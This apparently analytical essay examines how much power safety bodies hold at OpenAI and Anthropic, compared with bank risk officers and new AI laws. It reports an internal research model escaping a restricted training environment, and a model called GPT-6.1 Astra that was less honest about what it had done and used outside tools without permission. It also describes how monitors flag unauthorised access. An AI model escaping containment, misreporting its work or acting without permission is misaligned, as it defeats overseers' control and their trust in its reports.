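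OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the date of each recommendation the advisory group made on Astra and whether leadership followed it. A record of this advice should exist, because the framework commits OpenAI to documenting the reports the group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Publishing those details would show outsiders what the group and leadership had each wanted, without revealing anything useful for building or misusing the model.

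### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI also gave staff a delegated stop power, which is advance authority from leadership to stop an activity under certain conditions. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity while it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any reasoning they can read for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

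Under the rule, a flagged training run is supposed to stop if the evidence about it is still unclear after half an hour. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in a dispute over a release it usually falls on the safety lead. It also means that nobody has to decide whether the delay is worth the money while the chief executive is asking when the run will finish.

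However, this rule applies only after an alert, so an engineer who is worried about a run the monitors haven't flagged has no power under it. Before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run that used tools. The company had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Broader monitoring should catch more of those signs, but a company could also let staff start the 30-minute clock themselves.

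OpenAI's description doesn't cover who may restart a paused run, or what happens when the research team calls an alert false and the safety team disagrees. If an executive can restart the run an hour later, the staff have only delayed it by an hour. That delay could still be very valuable during a cyberattack, when a model can do a lot of damage in minutes, but it would help little in a dispute about whether to train the model at all.

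### An alert and a second pause

On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's incident report. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

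If this alert was serious enough to trigger the 30-minute deadline, the run continued for about two hours after staff should have paused it. TechSpot does not report that any executive tried to keep it going. The person who acknowledged the alert may have expected the automatic shutdown to work. Staff with full authority to stop a dangerous run can still fail to do so because they haven't practised, or because they think an automatic system has already stopped it.

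On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The pause also covered evaluations and running its most capable models with tools. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again. It would start a new training run with better alignment rather than resume training the model that had escaped. The US government was not forcing it to stop. Condon reports that President Trump, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

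OpenAI announced on 23 October, about four weeks after the pause began, that it had resumed frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had by then built offline training environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported the restart. It is unclear whether the runs resumed in October included the large one that OpenAI had restarted on 28 August.

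The second pause probably cost OpenAI more than the first, and the *Preparedness Framework* played a smaller part in it. OpenAI linked the decision to the escape rather than to a new capability rating. The company again set its own condition for resuming and decided when it had met it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days into the second pause, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October but changed its mind after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks by itself, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about proceeding without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

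Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Zeff called it a cancellation. "Cancellation" seems more accurate, because OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later models instead.

OpenAI changed its launch plan after its researchers found a problem, which is better evidence of safety staff's influence than the August pause. The problem was outside the framework's three tracked abilities, although OpenAI does treat unauthorised action by a model as one way that a Critical model could cause severe harm. The researchers' findings therefore seem to have influenced the decision without a High or Critical rating. Days later, David Robinson complained that OpenAI strengthens its safeguards after problems emerge. The decision partly counters that complaint, because testers found this fault before release.

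But OpenAI has not disclosed whether any executive wanted to launch the model anyway, and the circumstances made it unusually easy to hold back. The company had already paused training, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Greg Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable than the one it was dropping. Cancelling a flagship model just before a rival launched its own would have been much harder.

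## Board committees and trusts designed to outlast a dispute

In 2026, OpenAI's leadership announced its pauses in training and decided when to end them. A safety body's authority is more secure if the chief executive can't abolish it, replace its members or rewrite its rules. Two frontier developers have tried to create such a body. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee backed by agreements with two state attorneys general, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that owns a special share letting it choose most of the company's board.

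Neither body is publicly known to have enforced a decision against a chief executive who refused to accept it. The legal documents are therefore the best guide to what would happen, but the companies have not published some of the most important ones.

### From advice to approval

From May to September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead the Safety and Security Committee, so he was advising the directors on how to supervise him. On 15 September, the nonprofit's directors gave the committee authority to oversee and review how OpenAI develops and deploys models. They acted by unanimous written consent, so Altman, as a director, must have agreed.

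The committee was still a self-created role, because the board could have taken back its new authority. This changed in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

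OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan under pressure from Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who then negotiated conditions for the new plan. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI. Jennings announced similar conditions for Delaware.

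### What the committee may stop

Under both sets of conditions, the committee may require safeguards and may halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This adds substantially to the *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains. The committee doesn't have to show that a model has reached the High level or that anyone has broken a rule.

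California also required the business to sign a contract with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. A right of approval should be stronger than a right to intervene, because leadership has to go to the committee before acting. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need approval, or whether leadership may go ahead if the committee hasn't answered in time. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months of the new structure and asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording.

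The Hugging Face incident shows why the wording matters, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved and had no release to halt. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and its power to require safeguards might extend to stopping a test, but the only stop the California agreement mentions is halting a release. Not For Private Gain notes that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted the committee.

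The conditions also require the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security matter. Committee members have the same duty. If a director votes to hold back a profitable model, this rule protects them from the complaint that they neglected investors. It doesn't oblige anyone to vote that way, since a director can honestly believe that releasing the model would serve the mission.

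### Members and staff

The California agreement has few rules about who sits on the committee. The chair must be a director of the Foundation and not of the business. Zico Kolter, the first chair under the agreement, may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives whatever information its directors receive. This access doesn't help him learn about anything leadership withholds from those directors.

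No clause covers who appoints the other members, how long they serve or when they can be removed. Because the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, that board presumably decides. Altman is one of its directors, so he has a vote but can't replace a member by himself.

The larger difficulty is that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also run the business they are supposed to supervise. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the committee, would meet the requirement if he is a director of the Foundation and stays off the business's board. OpenAI did not respond when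 CalMatters asked, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), what else would protect the Foundation's independence.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for overseeing the business. But the California agreement requires the business to give the Foundation reasonable services and personnel without charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Superalignment team never had such a strong claim on the company's resources.

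But the Foundation has to make the request. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the business is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A board that sees its role this way may request few safety staff.

### Notice, enforcement and how the agreement ends

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

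- a change of control of the business;
- a change to the business's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the business's directors, or otherwise materially weakens its special voting shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

OpenAI only has to give "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum number of days, so it could arguably give notice the day before. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

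The notice rules give both officials time to object to these changes or ask a court to step in, but not a veto. California may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the changes on the 21-day list. Senior people from the business must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet them twice a year.

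The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the California agreement. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so neither Altman nor the Foundation's board can cancel it alone. In this respect, the committee is far more secure than OpenAI's safety staff or the Safety Advisory Group.

The agreement leaves room for argument about how permanent the committee's main power is. Under it, the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to halt releases, but the next sentence requires notice of any material change to the committee's authority. California could argue that the power to halt is fixed and that the notice rule applies to smaller changes. OpenAI could reply that requiring notice of material changes makes little sense unless the Foundation may make them.

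The Foundation also controls the business only as long as it keeps its special voting shares, which its board may decide to give up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but the agreement doesn't require California's consent.

A future attorney general could also agree to weaker terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor may care less about this agreement than the officials who spent a year negotiating it.

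### Two requests for delay

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information before final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

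Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does, although he had some reason to describe his own committee as effective. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether the requests came before or after the restructuring. Because leadership complied, the episodes don't show what would have happened if it had refused.

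OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), so the decision doesn't count as a third example on the available evidence.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a nonprofit parent. The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It acquired this right in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers, describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

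The trust has five trustees when it is full. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). A one-year term can make an overseer cautious, as it may at OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but a trustee who wants another term depends on the other trustees rather than on the chief executive.

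In October 2026 the trust had four members, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

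None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees' lack of a safety background matters less than it would on a committee that judged each model, because their main task is to choose directors. But they need to know enough to recognise a director who will take a technical warning seriously.

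The trust's power to choose directors does not give it direct control over releases. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a say in a few matters, such as a risk report that relies heavily on the behaviour of competitors, but otherwise a trustee who wants a model held back has to depend on the directors. loops found that Anthropic's charter entitles the trust to advance warning of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), goes further, reporting that the trust can block important decisions under terms the company has not disclosed. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

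Those directors have a less protective duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director is therefore allowed to give some weight to lost revenue when voting on a delay, while a director of OpenAI's business is not.

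The trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to in October. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May, and loops reported on 7 October that his seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, against three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could restore their majority by electing someone, and the long vacancy suggests that they didn't expect to need it soon.

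### Who can overrule the trust

For years, the main worry about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was that investors could abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not made clear. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. The charter requires the trust's consent before the trust's share can be converted into ordinary stock. Having found no provision there for a supermajority to terminate the arrangement, loops concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

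The October filing shifts most of this power from investors to the seven co-founders. When Anthropic sells shares to the public, a company owned by the founders will receive one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Public investors will share the other 49.9%, and new stock can't dilute the founders' vote. Amazon and Google, which supplied much of Anthropic's capital, are among the holders of a class that normally has no votes.

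Employees other than the founders will receive another class of stock, with votes on only a few matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The founders' share disappears once the company that owns it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So the trust is weakest now, while the people it might have to restrain are still in charge.

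There is a reasonable case for letting someone overrule the trust. Its five members choose their own successors, and if they made a serious mistake or came under the influence of someone with bad intentions, there would otherwise be no remedy. Requiring both founders and employees to agree is a fairly demanding test, and Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than its investors do. But employees own shares too, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

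### If OpenAI's chief executive refused a delay

Suppose that a company has finished a very profitable model. The safety body wants to hold it for three months, the chief executive refuses, and nearly all staff and investors support him. At OpenAI, the dispute could go through these steps:

1. **The committee orders the delay.** It has the authority to do this, but it depends on leadership for accurate test results, delivered before the launch.

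2. **The chief executive refuses.** If he launches the model, the business probably breaches its contract with the Foundation. The committee can't dismiss him, and it has no staff who could switch the model off. The employees who run the servers take their instructions from him.

3. **The Foundation's board chooses a side.** It could sue under the contract, or replace the business's directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. It could also narrow the committee's authority or change its members. The committee depends most on goodwill here, because almost all of these directors also sit on the business's board. Altman is one of them, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so it's unclear whether he could vote.

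4. **An attorney general goes to court.** California doesn't need the Foundation's permission to enforce the agreement, and a judge could order OpenAI to hold the model while the case continued. But the agreement doesn't expressly require anyone to report that leadership has defied the committee, so an official might learn of it from the launch. The official would also have to be willing to take on one of the state's largest companies over a technical judgement.

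5. **Staff and investors respond.** Investors can't vote out the directors, but they can refuse to provide more money. Staff can resign, and no court would make them return.

A board facing a staff revolt can more easily uphold a decision to delay a model than a decision to dismiss a chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they needed the employees to keep the company running without him. A delay only requires the company not to release the model, and employees who resign can't lawfully take it with them. A court order enforcing the delay would still hold if most of the staff left, but directors who feared those departures might reverse their decision before a judge heard the case.

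### If Anthropic's chief executive refused a delay

At Anthropic, the trust would have to work through the board. If it had filled its empty seat and all four of its directors favoured the delay, they would win by four votes to three. If the seat were still empty and the other votes were the same, the board would be tied at three votes each, and the chief executive would break the tie unless the dispute counted as a conflict of interest. The trust's directors are supposed to use their own judgement, and one of them might agree with the chief executive. The trust could remove that director and elect another if it found a suitable person in time.

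A majority of the board could fire a chief executive who defied it. Anthropic's trust is better placed in this respect than OpenAI's committee, because no Anthropic executive is currently a trustee and the trust can replace four directors without approval from anyone who works for the company.

The founders and employees could then respond. In this example, the employees support the chief executive. If most of the founders do too, the two groups can overrule the trust. If the founders can't reach a majority, Lichtenberg explains, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and the investors also support the chief executive. Assuming this rule applies to a vote on the trust's powers, the trust would prevail only if most founders turned against him or the employees changed their minds.

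The delay might still run its full length if the founders and employees were slow to organise their votes. If that took four months, a three-month delay would be over before they could cancel it, but the trust's order would have little effect if they could act within a week.

Anthropic has no agreement with an attorney general like the ones OpenAI has. Delaware law allows stockholders with large enough holdings to sue over whether a public benefit corporation's directors have properly balanced its purposes, but these investors want the model released. On paper, OpenAI's committee has the better chance of winning this dispute, because an official outside the company can enforce its decision. The committee would need that official to act quickly and the Foundation's board not to abandon it first.

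### Does a power count if nobody uses it?

Defenders of such bodies can argue that a lack of open conflict does not show a lack of power. A chief executive who knows that the committee can halt a launch has good reason to agree when it asks for a two-week delay, and Kolter's account of delays without pushback is consistent with this. The trust can influence a company even less visibly, by deciding who sits on the board and therefore who questions the chief executive at every ordinary meeting. Publicly removing directors would alarm investors and staff, so sensible trustees would rarely do it, even if they were very powerful.

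The objection is that a powerless body could have the same record. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for never publicly demonstrating that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. The public would see no dispute whether the trust always got its way quietly or never asked for anything unwelcome.

An accepted request is stronger evidence of a committee's authority when leadership had more reason to refuse it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's committee has real authority or none. Leadership would accept 95% of requests from a committee with real authority, but it would also accept 80% of a powerless committee's requests for short, convenient delays, because arguing would be more trouble. Two accepted requests should then raise the observer's confidence that the committee has real authority from 50%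 to only about 59%. If the requests were instead for delays of several months, which a powerless committee might get only 20% of the time, two acceptances would raise it to about 96%.

OpenAI could therefore settle much of the question about its committee by disclosing how long the two delays lasted and what leadership had wanted to do. The California agreement already requires a public report on the company's mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked that the report include the committee's interventions. Anthropic's trust has no known interventions to disclose, but the company could publish the full terms on which founders and employees may overrule the trustees, including how much notice they must give.

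## What law adds: bank risk officers and the new AI statutes

The chief risk officer of a large British bank has much the same problem as a safety lead at a frontier developer. She estimates how much the bank could lose and objects when the colleagues who bring in the money want to take too much risk. But the bank didn't invent her post and can't change all of its terms, because Parliament and two regulators set some of them. The regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises their conduct.

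### How the law supports a chief risk officer

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the banking crisis. Under the regime, a bank chooses a candidate for a senior post, but a regulator must judge the candidate fit before the appointment. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018) lists the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit among the posts that need this approval.

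Regulatory approval makes it harder for a chief executive to replace an awkward risk officer with an obedient one, because the regulator must accept the successor. The regulator can also ask what happened to the previous officer. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership picks the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group without needing outside approval.

The bank also gives the regulators a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what each senior manager answers for. This makes it harder for executives to claim after a failure that someone else was responsible. When OpenAI divided its preparedness work among several teams, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Preparedness team still existed. A bank that reorganised its risk department in this way would have to show the regulators who had taken over each duty.

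The third support is personal liability. Regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives her a reason to object and an argument to use in the meeting. The chief executive is also a senior manager under the regime, which helps her even more, because he may have to personally defend a decision to overrule a well-documented warning. No comparable rule applies to the head of an AI company who overrules a safety adviser.

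The European Union's 2013 capital requirements directive restricts the dismissal of a bank's head of risk. She must be an independent senior manager with direct access to the directors who supervise management, and the bank may not remove her without those directors' prior approval. This doesn't guarantee her job, but the chief executive must first justify the removal to directors who can refuse it. By contrast, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of its top preparedness job in 2024 without announcing the change.

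An AI company could copy most of these arrangements in its own policies. For example, it could have the board approve the appointment and removal of its safety lead, and publish a list of the lead's duties. But if the law required these arrangements, the chief executive couldn't withdraw them in the middle of a dispute.

### Britain is loosening the regime

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden, and some of the protections are changing. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out plans to let banks fill some senior posts by vetting candidates themselves and notifying the regulators. The government also intends to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and leave the matter to the regulators' rulebooks.

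On 22 October, the regulators proposed using these powers to replace approval with notification for some senior posts, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). People in those posts would remain personally liable. The FCA acknowledged that it could end up with less information and fewer tools for preventing harm.

The chief risk officer of a large bank is unlikely to get the lighter treatment, since many respondents to the government's consultation wanted regulators to keep assessing the most critical posts. But a minority warned that a firm might make an unsuitable appointment under internal pressure, for instance from its parent company, and that warning would apply to any safety post. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* had a similar worry.

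HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that since 24 April firms have had up to six months to report changes to a statement of responsibilities. If a statement changes several times in that period, they need to submit only the latest version. A bank could therefore move a duty from its risk officer to a second person in May and to a third in September, and the regulators might receive only the September version.

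The other change lets a stand-in serve longer without approval. A bank used to have 12 weeks to obtain approval for a stand-in, but it now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in may do the job until the regulators decide. They aim to decide within two months, so a person they have never approved could run a bank's risk department for nearly five months. The stand-in must follow the conduct rules for senior managers, which is some protection. At an AI company, though, five months could easily be long enough for a stand-in to approve a major release.

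The reforms mostly reduce checks before an appointment and keep accountability after a failure. That may be sensible in banking, where a regulator can often fine a firm and make it compensate its customers. It would be less suitable for an AI model that could cause thousands of deaths, because a fine afterwards would repair very little of the harm.

Ireland is moving the same way. Its central bank plans to require advance vetting for 60% fewer financial posts, after an outside review found its list was much longer than other countries' lists, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

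So legal protections can change too, but they change slowly and in public. The British government asked for evidence on the regime in 2023, consulted on new legislation in July 2025 and introduced a bill in May 2026. The bill was still in the House of Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). Over roughly the same period, Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

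### Does protection work in banks?

The best-known British case of a risk manager losing his job is Paul Moore's. He was head of group regulatory risk at the bank HBOS until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the directors that the bank was growing too fast and had an aggressive sales culture. He also said that his successor came from sales and had never run a risk department. By the time Moore testified, HBOS had nearly collapsed and had survived only through a takeover and public money.

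Crosby denied dismissing Moore for raising concerns. An investigation that HBOS commissioned from the accountants KPMG supported the bank, but KPMG was hardly neutral, since it was also the bank's auditor.

HBOS's dismissal of Moore does not by itself explain why the bank failed. Much of his work concerned how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies, so keeping him might not have prevented those loans. But a parliamentary commission on banking standards found in 2013 that the risk department had low status and that its leaders expected to make their careers elsewhere in the bank. A stronger department might have questioned the loans.

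The case also shows the limits of regulatory approval. In 2004, Britain already required regulators to approve people for important posts, under an earlier and weaker regime, but this didn't save Moore's job. A rule requiring the directors' consent would have forced them to consider his warnings, though they might well have sided with a chief executive whose bank was growing fast.

In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Finance*, the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of risk management at just over seventy large American bank holding companies. Their index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether she was among its best-paid executives, how her pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Relative pay may be a better sign of a risk officer's standing than her job title.

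During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits the next.

In a 2012 paper in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid examined how American banks' share returns and returns on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 were related to whom the chief risk officer reported to. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or somebody else, though this often meant smaller losses rather than gains. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

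These findings fit the idea that a risk officer needs standing and a route around the chief executive, but they don't prove that either makes a bank safer. Cautious directors may appoint a powerful risk officer and also lend carefully, whoever holds the post. Suppose 50 banks have cautious directors and 50 have bold ones, cautious banks fail 10% of the time and bold ones 30%, and risk officers make no difference. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones appoint a powerful officer, 14% of those banks will fail, compared with 26% of the others, so the officers will appear to have cut failures by nearly half.

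Ellul and Yerramilli tried to reduce this problem by also comparing each bank with itself over time. This accounts for lasting differences between banks, but not for a change in the board's attitude that leads to both a stronger risk officer and safer loans.

These studies are also difficult to use as an argument for a law because the American banks largely chose for themselves how much standing to give their risk officers. A law can force a reluctant bank to create the post and let the officer speak to the board, but it can't easily make the chief executive value the officer's opinion. Standing required by law could therefore have a smaller effect than standing a bank gives voluntarily.

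Credit Suisse, which failed in March 2023, had both a risk department and a regulator, FINMA, that never used its strongest powers. FINMA says it did carry out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank needed to act. It later asked for more powers, including the ability to fine banks and a Swiss version of the senior managers regime.

A regulator's backing does little for a risk officer if her colleagues expect its warnings to lead only to more warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a theory of regulation in which mild measures work because banks believe severe ones could follow. They roughly estimate that bank supervisors use the milder measures a thousand times for each use of the most severe. A rarely used power can still work, as long as the bank doesn't conclude that the regulator would never use it.

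Regulators have good reason to hesitate before closing a bank or even criticising it publicly, because either can start the panic they want to prevent. Delaying an AI model's release by a month is much less dangerous, so an AI regulator might find its strongest power easier to use, at least until customers depend on the model.

### What the AI laws require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

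| | Named responsible person | Protection from removal | Protection for whistleblowers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, the company describes its own governance | Only from retaliation for protected reports | Yes, for staff who deal with the gravest risks | No, fines after a violation |
| RAISE Act | No officer approved by a regulator | No | None of its own | No, fines after a violation |
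| EU code and AI Act | Executives and a board-level body must hold set duties | No | Yes | Yes, held by the European Commission |

None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a company's safety lead or the board to consent before the company removes one. Those two requirements would most directly stop a chief executive from replacing a safety lead who objects.

SB 53 can still help a safety lead because it makes the company's own promises enforceable. If the published framework requires her signature before a release, launching without it would violate the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks. If a draft announcement claims that all the tests are complete when they aren't, she can warn that publishing it might be illegal, which is a stronger objection than embarrassment.

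However, under SB 53 the company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A developer that wants to avoid violations therefore has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. OpenAI's chief executive wouldn't violate SB 53 by overruling the Safety Advisory Group, because the company's framework allows it. The maximum fine is also tiny relative to OpenAI's revenue.

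The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The amended act includes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, so AI and bank regulation may come to share some staff and practices.

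The EU code comes closest to the rules for banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a company to assign responsibility for checking how well it manages severe risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code also asks for an executive, for instance a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors this work and isn't also responsible for core business such as research or product development.

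That condition fits awkwardly with OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026, which put safety and research under one executive. OpenAI may comply by giving the monitoring duty to somebody else. But the safety teams would then work for someone other than the person who formally holds the duty under the code, and in a dispute they would probably pay more attention to their own boss.

Under the code, companies should also provide suitable resources, including staff and computing power, for managing these risks. The Superalignment team could have cited such a clause when managers refused its requests, though the company would still have decided what was suitable.

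Only European law gives an outside body an express power to stop a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A safety lead can't use this power herself. She can give the Commission information, but the Commission must then understand the problem and decide to act, perhaps within the few days before a launch.

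### Protection for people who report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that the company has violated SB 53.

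If a safety lead makes such a report and loses her job two weeks later, she first has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps her because the company has most of the documents about its own motives.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. A warning sent through the channel can bypass a manager who would rather not pass it on. But a quarterly briefing could easily come after the release that prompted the warning.

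The protection is weaker for some of the objections safety leads make most often. A lead who argues that a week of testing was too short may have no evidence of a specific danger, because the tests were meant to find it. The law also doesn't list reports to outside evaluators as protected, so it might not help a researcher in the position Tomek Korbak described after his dismissal in October 2026. The section doesn't cover engineers whose jobs don't involve safety, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

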